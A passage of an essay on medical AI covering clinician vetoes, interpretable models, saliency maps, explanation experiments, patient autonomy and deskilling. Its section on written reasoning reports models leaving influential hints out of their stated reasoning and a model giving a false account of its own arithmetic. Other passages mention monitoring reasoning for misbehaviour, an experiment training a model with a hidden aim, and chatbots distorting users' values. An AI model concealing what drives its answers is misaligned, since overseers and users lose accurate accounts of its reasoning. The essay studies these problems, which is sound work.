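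She would probably catch it, because a tenfold dose looks absurd to anyone with her training. A deadly error that looked like an ordinary dose would be no easier to spot than the machine's other mistakes, and she might be less alert to it after months without seeing one. So the argument supports a veto against failures that the machine doesn't detect but a person easily would.

Even then, the person doesn't always have to approve each case. The pharmacy could program a maximum dose and have the pharmacist check only recommendations above it. A radiologist on the loop who notices that the machine hasn't flagged any scans all morning can switch it off without having read any of them. For failures like this, being able to stop the whole system may protect patients better than overriding one decision at a time.

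### What a hospital would have to measure

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. A hospital can therefore find out whether letting radiologists overrule the machine improves accuracy by counting the right and wrong overrides. To do this, it has to save the machine's answer before the radiologist sees the scan, record the radiologist's decision, and then find out whether the woman had cancer.

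The last step, finding out whether the override was right, is difficult in some cases. If the radiologist recalls a woman whom the machine cleared, further tests will soon show who was right. But if she clears a woman whom the machine flagged, nobody does a biopsy, and the override will look right until a cancer appears. The hospital would have to follow these women at least until their next screening, or invite some of them for further tests. Without this follow-up, it will overestimate the value of the veto.

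The hospital would also need a lot of cases. With the 90% machine, the radiologist made 850 overrides in 10,000 decisions, of which 400 were right and 450 wrong. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 27,000 decisions, which might take a small hospital several years.

The count of overrides shows whether the veto helps but not how to improve it. If the radiologist misses most of the machine's errors, she may need more time or fewer scans. If she rejects too many of its correct readings, she may need to see how often her past overrides were wrong. To tell these problems apart, the hospital could mix old scans with known outcomes into her work and give some of them a wrong machine reading. The wrong readings should be about as rare as they are in practice. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, half of the recommendations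 were wrong, and a doctor who sees errors that often is likely to be more alert than one who sees them once in ten or a hundred cases.

The hospital should count missed cancers and false alarms separately, and record how many minutes the review adds and whether patients come to harm while they wait. It should also break the results down by radiologist and by the machine's confidence, since a veto that does harm overall may still help in uncertain cases or when the best radiologists use it. It would have to repeat these measurements whenever the developer updates the machine, because if an update raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, the same radiologist's veto could start adding more errors than it prevents.

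## Do explanations cost accuracy, and do they help?

A radiologist who could see why a machine had flagged a scan might better judge when to overrule it. But if explanations are available only from a less accurate machine, using it may lead to missed cancers even if her judgement improves. Whether a hospital should require explanations therefore depends on how much accuracy it would lose and how many mistakes the explanations would help people catch.

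### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explanations often don't reduce accuracy, because people can use an interpretable model instead of a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, debts or past arrests.

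Her main example is COMPAS, the secret program that informs American bail decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model with only three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

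It predicts that nobody else will be arrested. Its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS.

A short model also gives fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If typists enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows to consider it herself. Rudin says COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not realise this.

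The COMPAS comparison shows that secrecy did not make predictions more accurate, but it does not show that complexity never does. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Reoffending is also hard for anyone to predict. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Florida data, while a formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Such records may contain little else that a complex model could use to improve its predictions.

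### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's general argument concerns the "Rashomon set", which takes its name from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let *L(f)* be the error rate of a model *f*, let *L\** be the lowest error rate of any available model, and let *ε* be a small margin. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L\* + ε

If the best model is wrong about 33% of defendants and the margin is one percentage point, every model that is wrong about 34% or fewer belongs to the set.

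*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set of models must contain a simple one. The main condition is that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones. For example, a table with a few age bands can approximate a smooth curve relating age to risk. If the set is large enough to include a complicated model and every model close to it, it also includes the simple approximation.

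The set tends to be large when chance plays a big part in the outcome. Suppose a complicated model correctly puts the risk of arrest for each of 100 defendants at 52%, while a simple table puts it at 48%. The complicated model predicts that all 100 will be arrested, and the table predicts that none will. The complicated model is right for 52 defendants and the table for 48, so the table makes only four more errors even though the two disagree about every defendant. But if two models disagree about whether 100 photographs show a dog, one of them is wrong each time. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses this distinction to explain why neural networks transformed image recognition but made little difference to predictions about outcomes such as reoffending.

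An organisation can roughly estimate the set's size by running several very different algorithms on the same data, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests. If they score about the same, the set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

Finding one can still be difficult. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

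The number *λ* sets the penalty for complexity. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one error in every 100 cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to avoid checking them all.

The 100 defendants also illustrate a problem with the view that proven accuracy is enough. Two models can be almost equally accurate overall and still lead to different decisions about whether to jail a particular man. A court that cites only its model's accuracy has not told him why it chose that model over a similarly accurate one that would have led to his release.

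### What the benchmarks found

Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, such as the newer model that Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia patients. These models add up a separate score for each factor. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine (EBM) as a leading example.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found "no strict trade-off". Later studies of single fields found similar results. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that an explainable boosting machine (EBM) predicted loan defaults at least as well as XGBoost, a popular black box. On one dataset, using 10 factors instead of 86 made little difference. *Target leakage,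 not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with nine other models for heart disease. The EBM scored 0.8430, and the best-known black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while one of the black boxes took 19 minutes.

A broader test is less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares sixteen types of model on 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand. It rates them with the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead over another should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed model's, on average.

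| Model, in its strongest version | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (black box) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest (black box) | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model (interpretable) | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. But Elo doesn't measure how large the wins are. If an EBM ranked 85 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly, removing 14.4% of its errors would raise the number of correctly ranked pairs to about 87. That improvement might matter to a hospital with thousands of patients. The gap between the EBM and the linear model is somewhat larger.

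Black boxes have improved since then. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reports that its strongest version scored 1723 on TabArena, against 1482 for RealMLP. A finding that interpretable models match black boxes can therefore go out of date.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on which interpretable model people choose. *XNNTab* (2025) includes a dataset on which logistic regression scored 0.36 out of 1 and XGBoost scored 0.97. A decision tree, which a person can also follow if it is small, scored 0.93. Anyone who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that an interpretable model had to be far less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so no single method is a reliable first choice.

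Even a good interpretable model can be less accurate than a black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), XGBoost predicted which hospital patients would fall better than an interpretable model, which was still a substantial improvement on the tool already in use. A hospital would be making a mistake if it rejected both models because the more accurate one was not explainable.

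Benchmarks probably understate the value of a readable model, because they keep the data fixed. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the original data. The readable models let the engineers spot errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This seems easy to justify for loans and bail, since it doesn't reduce accuracy and makes sellers look for an alternative, which they might not do otherwise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered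 an interpretable model, which did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

### Images and free text

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and free text. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so nobody can write a useful rule about the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram the way a bank can write a rule about debt. Buijsman points out that people recognise cats easily but cannot state rules that define what a cat looks like, and that this is why engineers turned to machine learning. Babic and colleagues add that some complex models may have no simple alternative that performs equally well.

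For images, Rudin responds by redefining interpretability to include networks that learn typical parts of each kind of object, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and classify a new picture by its resemblance to those parts. The networks calculate their answers from these resemblances, so the resemblances are not a post hoc explanation. She reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and others described a similar network for lumps on mammograms, which compares the edge of a lump with edges that radiologists have labelled.

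A radiologist would have a reason to overrule such a system if it labelled an edge ragged and she could see that it was smooth. But she still couldn't follow how the network calculates that two edges are similar. The mammogram network was also trained on a small collection of images and has not been tested in anything like the Swedish MASAI trial. A bank can therefore expect to find an interpretable model that loses little accuracy, but the hospital can't yet count on finding one.

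### How a heatmap works, and fails

The hospital might keep its black box and add heatmaps, also called saliency maps. For each pixel, one common method calculates how much the model's cancer score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effects red.

A heatmap can mark a lump in red without showing that the machine recognised it. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two almost identical heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". People who saw only the first would think the network had recognised the dog's face, although nearly the same heatmap is given as the explanation for labelling the dog a flute.

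In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found a more serious fault. They replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some methods passed this test, but others still produced neat outlines of the object, apparently because they mainly detect edges in the picture. In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran several tests on eight methods using chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. Buijsman is right that some heatmaps reflect part of a model's behaviour, but a doctor can't tell whether a particular heatmap does so by looking at it.

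An explanation of predictions from tables can match a model's predictions and still cite the wrong factor. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends such explanations by using them alone to make predictions, which are nearly as good as the black box's on the datasets it examines. But Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race. An explanation based on the second model could then wrongly attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to his being Black, and he would contest something the first model had not done.

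Programming mistakes can also produce false explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports one that was caught while the paper's test was being developed. The obvious way of reading one method's output reversed every explanation, so a factor that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The researchers now guard against this by running the method on a model whose behaviour they already know. A bank explaining a real black box has no known behaviour to check the explanations against.

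### Do explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then received predictions from either a sound model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, have a strong tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half also saw heatmaps. For a biased model, these highlighted irrelevant features, such as bone, which should have alerted the clinicians to a problem with the model.

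| Model | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. Even that gain may have been chance, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 points of further harm and 7 points of benefit. The biases were crude and the heatmaps showed them fairly clearly, so the result is discouraging for subtler faults. Clinicians might still learn to read heatmaps better with training.

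In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the patient's own X-ray, and others saw a similar X-ray from an earlier patient. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the earlier case. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Marking the area helped physicians accept good advice more than showing an earlier case did, but neither explanation protected them well from bad advice.

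Language models produce a similar pattern. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes and an AI system that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggestion easy to verify. Few explanations in medicine make an answer easier to check. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow is a cancer. This may be why explanations did not significantly improve how well people and machines did together in the 106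 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Even a fully interpretable model may not help its users. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's calculation were better at guessing what it would predict. But they were no better at using its advice and worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

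### When a machine gives its reasons in words

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem of opacity, because the written steps may not include what produced the answer. A doctor could read that the patient's fever began after a trip, that a blood count is low and that malaria is therefore likely, and still not know what led the model to that diagnosis.

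In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked a model each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was less visible, longer reasoning did not guarantee honesty, and the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average.

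Anthropic's researchers also looked inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Its answer was correct, but its explanation came from what people write about addition.

Later tests gave a more favourable result for hard problems. In August 2025 the research organisation METR tested models with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they were using the hint. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning was much better for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally made detection easier. The models in all these tests are now old,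 so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the tests suggest that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer, and least informative when a small bias could change the answer without it.

A patient might worry about this kind of bias. If a model gave less weight to a woman's pain because of her sex, its explanation could omit this and list plausible medical reasons instead. A hospital could test for the bias by giving the model the same case with only the patient's sex changed. The written reasons would still be useful because a doctor could check them against the records, for example to see whether the blood count is low.

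### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

People misreport their reasons too, leaving out real influences as the language models did with their hints. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no.

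John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People expect a judge to explain a sentence by her beliefs and aims, not by what her neurons did, and Zerilli and colleagues think a similar level of explanation should be enough for a machine. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a stricter standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, using automated transport as an example.

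Scale is one reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. If one radiologist unconsciously dismisses a certain kind of shadow, her colleagues may catch what she misses. But if a machine makes the same error, every hospital that uses it will miss the same cancers. Another reason is that people have a fair idea of how other people go wrong. A tired driver may react slowly, but a few stickers on a stop sign won't make him mistake it for a speed limit sign. Researchers have used stickers to make image recognition systems do exactly that.

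London used mistaken medical theories to argue that explanations are unreliable. Buijsman replies that the doctors who held these theories made bad decisions because they had bad reasons, so knowing those reasons is useful. Because surgeons said why they preferred radical mastectomies, other doctors could test the belief and show that it was wrong. A stated reason can therefore be useful even if it is false, as long as it is specific enough to test and the person who gives it will act on the result.

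Researchers can give a machine the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time, which they couldn't do with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A judge asked to sentence the same burglar again would remember the first time. This suggests that judges should give reasons and answer questions about them, while a machine's developers should show whether its decisions change when irrelevant details do. The developers' requirement is stricter than anything people ask of judges, but they can meet it without making the machine interpretable.

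### What would make a requirement worth its cost

Suppose a black box reads scans correctly 92% of the time and the best interpretable model 90%. The interpretable model is worth the loss in accuracy only if a radiologist who uses it can bring the final result above 92%. If she corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its right answers, this means

0.90(1 − w) + 0.10c > 0.92

The radiologist in the earlier examples corrected 40% of a model's errors and wrongly overrode 5% of its correct answers. At the same rates, she would reach only 89.5% accuracy with the interpretable model. If she still overrode 5% of correct answers, she would have to correct more than 65% of the errors to make up for that model's lower accuracy. But if seeing the model's reasons cut her unnecessary overrides to 2%, correcting 38% would be enough. An explanation can therefore make up for lost accuracy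 by helping her recognize when the model is right, even if it never helps her find an extra mistake.

A trial could measure both shares by randomly assigning radiologists to the black box, the black box with heatmaps, or the interpretable model. The black box should also read a group of scans alone, because the radiologists might make its results worse. Some of the machine's errors should come from a hidden fault, such as reliance on a scanner mark.

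Such a trial would not measure any benefit that comes before the hospital uses the machine. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed the asthma rule before any hospital relied on it, which could have protected every later patient. To measure this benefit, researchers could plant faults in several models and ask teams of doctors and engineers to find them. Some teams would get a readable model, some a black box with post hoc explanations, and others only the test results.

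Two experiments come close to testing whether reviewers find more planted faults with a readable model than with good test results. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues found that post hoc explanations did little to help people find faults they didn't already suspect. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed. The training data helped, so the experiment doesn't show how much the teams gained from looking inside the model. If reviewers did find many more faults with a readable model, a hospital would have reason to accept a small loss of accuracy, even if its radiologists never read an explanation.

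## Whose autonomy is at stake, and can a delegated decision be taken back?

A model that the radiologist can understand, or a working veto, may help the radiologist overrule a machine, but neither gives the patient any say. If the radiologist clears a scan that the machine flagged, the radiologist's decision replaces the machine's, and the patient may never learn that her scan was flagged.

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and do not result from manipulation or distortion. Agency means that she has real options and can act on her values. A patient who knows what she wants from cancer treatment but can get only one drug has authenticity but not much agency. Another patient can choose between five drugs and takes the top one because a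 screen shows it in green. She has agency, but her choice may not reflect her own values.

A veto protects the doctor's professional agency, but it helps the patient only if the doctor knows what the patient wants and uses the veto to get it. The doctor might instead use it to impose a personal preference for aggressive treatment. To judge whether a choice is authentic, Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who asks whether the person would feel alienated from the choice if they reflected on it critically. Recording which treatments patients accept is not enough to establish this.

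### The values in a ranking

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Watson sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by "disease-free survival". McDougall argued that such a ranking contains a value judgement, because some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid harsh treatment. She also worried that doctors and patients would not notice this, since the computer would seem to have worked out the right answer. A doctor could still ask about the patient's wishes afterwards, but McDougall thought those wishes should shape the ranking from the start.

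Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has three options. She values a month of severe illness at a fraction *q* of a month in which she feels fairly well, so each treatment is worth

well months + q × severely ill months

A machine that ranks by length of life in effect sets *q* at 1. This patient cares more about comfort and sets it at 0.2. The figures are invented.

| Treatment | Well months | Severely ill months | Value if q = 1 | Value if q = 0.2 |
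|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 5 | 9 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Comfort care only | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7.2 |

The machine ranks first the treatment that the patient would rank last. Intensive chemotherapy is better than the milder kind only for patients who set *q* above 0.5. Yet the machine's forecasts may all be correct, and a doctor who checks them for mistakes would then find none and have no reason to use her veto.

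Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, makes three objections to McDougall. The first, that Watson is machine learning and that calling it AI exaggerates the threat, does little to answer her. He also argues that a system with enough data could take patients' values into account, probably better than an overworked oncologist. Finally, he argues that Watson only advises, and that the doctor and patient still decide together. Doctors could always pressure patients by how they presented the options, so he thinks this danger is not special to machines.

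The distinction between advice and decisions is sound, but ranking the treatments goes beyond evidence because it requires choosing a value for *q*. The columns of well and ill months, by contrast, are evidence that any patient could use. Di Nucci also worries at the end that including the patient's point of view might make the machine's advice opaque and no longer purely medical, which is hard to reconcile with his second objection. A system could avoid both problems by showing the forecasts unranked, or by asking the patient about her priorities first and showing how her answers changed the order.

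McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she saw opportunities as well as risks in these systems. Di Nucci later came closer to her position. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela acknowledge that a company, IBM, made one contested goal the default when it chose disease-free survival. They add that a patient can at least challenge an oncologist who says "it's my first choice". If the oncologist says the treatment was Watson's first choice, she is deferring to something the patient can neither see nor question.

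Early studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. In a Thai study, they agreed 83% of the time, and some disagreements arose because local oncologists preferred non-US guidelines. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that agreement cannot show that a machine is better than the doctors. It also can't show that either chose what the patient would have wanted.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a more relevant measure called value-congruence, which researchers already use to test leaflets and other aids for patients. It compares the treatment a patient chooses with the values she states. A hospital could ask patients about their priorities before they see any options, show the machine's ranking to only some of them, and check whether those patients' choices matched their priorities less often than the other patients' choices did.

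### Refusing the machine or asking for it

A patient might also want a say in whether a machine is involved. In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their preferences, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about AI's effects on health care and society.

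A reply in the same journal, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but not all of this reasoning. If the right depended on having rational concerns, someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational. The reply bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so a patient would not have to defend her reasons. It would limit the right where honouring a refusal would make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

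In practice, the last two limits could remove most of the right. Suppose a hospital screens 50,000 women a year and uses a machine to read their mammograms, but 4% of the women refuse the machine. Their 2,000 scans would be too few to keep even one radiologist in practice by the standard of England's screening programme, which expects each reader to read at least 5,000 a year. These women would have to accept an out-of-practice reader or go elsewhere. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns language models, finds the case for refusal strongest when a model threatens privacy, human oversight or fair treatment, and weaker when a hospital would have to keep parallel staff and systems.

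*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* describes a pilot survey in which many professionals thought patients should be able to reject AI even if the choice was unwise. One asked what would become of that right if machines normally reported scans and humans "became deskilled or not available". Another feared that asking for consent would shift responsibility for the machine from professionals to patients.

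The counterpart to a right to refuse the machine would be a right to choose it. A woman who wants the machine because it misses fewer cancers has at least as good a reason as one who refuses it because she distrusts computers. Both are asking for a service, since a patient who refuses the machine but still wants a diagnosis needs a radiologist's time. The cost of each request depends mainly on what the hospital already has. A hospital that owns the machine could run it on one more scan for very little, but a hospital without one could not be expected to buy it for a single patient.

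Second opinions offer a partial solution. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients diagnosed with AI support should have a right to one, but that it need not come from a physician. A different machine could therefore provide it. This would be cheaper than keeping a human reader for everyone, but two machines that learned from similar data might make the same mistake, and a second machine would not help a patient who objects to machines as such.

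### What patients say and choose

In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published an influential set of experiments on resistance to medical AI. In one, they offered students a free test for stress. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only about 26% when a computer would, although they were told both were equally accurate. People seemed to resist mainly because they believed a machine would miss what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when a doctor made the decision and the machine only supported it.

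Since both were equally accurate, the students could choose the doctor without accepting a worse diagnosis. Their choice therefore does not show how many extra errors a patient would tolerate to have a doctor. Choice experiments can measure trade-offs like this by asking people to pick between arrangements that differ in several ways. In a Danish experiment that Ploug, Holm and others published in 2021, a doctor's final responsibility for treatment mattered most, with 47% of the weight in people's choices, compared with 27% for getting an explanation.

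Two surveys published in 2025 found that most patients wanted doctors to stay involved when AI is used in their care. Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 58% viewed AI in health care positively, but roughly 70% wanted explainable AI and a doctor in charge of the decision. Bersu Ozcan and colleagues asked 518 women at a Texas hospital about screening mammograms. Only about 4% would accept a reading by AI alone, while 71% wanted AI as a second reader. Katz's plan for New York therefore conflicts with what most of these women said they wanted.

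These answers are about a hypothetical machine, and people may change their minds once they know how well a real one performs. Patients who ask for a doctor's oversight probably also expect the doctor to have more than two seconds for each scan. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an older study, focus group participants wanted a doctor present, but they also wanted to choose whether an AI tool took part in their care, opt out if they felt strongly, and correct it if it was wrong about them.

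Patients also disagree with each other, so a majority's preference is a poor guide to what one woman wants. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, a 2025 announcement of a commentary he led, Ploug says patients attach different values to accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care.

OpenAI, which has an interest in the figure, reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Many of those people had no doctor to ask at that hour, so they were not choosing between a chatbot and a doctor.

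### When the alternative is no doctor

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a patient's right to refuse is meaningful only when there is a clinically reasonable alternative. But according to *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some settings. In tuberculosis screening, for example, the World Health Organization has since 2021 allowed programmes to use software instead of a human to read chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, partly because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists.

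In such a place, a man with a cough can have the machine's reading or none. By Prunkl's definition, the machine increases his agency because he can now find out whether he needs treatment. Withholding the reading until a radiologist arrived wouldn't protect any choice he has now. This is the strongest case for letting a machine decide alone, and it holds even if the machine is somewhat worse than a good radiologist, as long as its reading is better for patients than none.

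But governments and hospitals help determine whether a doctor is available. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* predicts that AI will fill gaps in care where staff are short, though not necessarily with care of equal quality. Di Nucci and colleagues warn that a poorer country might benefit more in the long run from spending on medical education than on licences for foreign software. A country without its own cancer specialists would also struggle to tell whether a system like Watson was giving good advice. Even if a machine is clearly better than nothing now, relying on it could leave patients still without a doctor in ten years.

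### Does the skill survive?

The hospital can take a decision back only if someone can still make it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen during some colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

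| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If relying on the machine caused this, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

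The study was observational, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find less. The last row of the table shows that, even with the machine's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it in the earlier period. This could mean that their skill fell by more than the machine made up for, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but could not rule out others.

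Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to highlight a growth, and searched less carefully when it was off. This lapse of attention would harm patients just as much in the short run, but doctors might recover from it within days, whereas a lost skill could take months or years to rebuild.

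Later experiments have looked at people who are still learning. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. Some people with AI did well, especially those who asked it to explain ideas instead of just having it write the code.

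The trial measured one short task, but it suggests a more lasting problem than the colonoscopy study does. An experienced radiologist who stops reading scans may recover her skill with practice, but a trainee who has always had the machine's answer has no earlier skill to recover. Hospitals might not notice the missing skill until the older radiologists retire.

### Personal decisions and chatbots

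People also hand over decisions that professionals never made for them, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to an estranged brother. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace her value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. These categories resemble Prunkl's account of authenticity.

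Only about 1 in 2,100 conversations carried a severe risk of distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 carried a severe risk of distorted actions. But a service with 10 million conversations a day would have more than 4,000 severe cases of the first kind every day. Severe cases were more common in personal matters such as relationships. In some, people asked what to say to a partner and sent the chatbot's words almost unchanged.

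Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average. But ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs that the person had adopted the chatbot's value judgement, or had acted on its advice and regretted it. A company that trained its chatbot mainly on immediate approval could therefore encourage advice that fails Christman's test for authenticity, because people would reject it on reflection.

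Sharma worked at Anthropic when the study came out. The classifier had access only to the conversation, so the study cannot show how often people's lives got worse. People can ask for advice without losing autonomy. They have always taken such questions to friends, parents and priests, and a woman who asks a chatbot to argue against her plan may understand her own values better afterwards. The risk is greater if she asks only for a verdict and the system has only her side of the story.

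### Many sensible delegations

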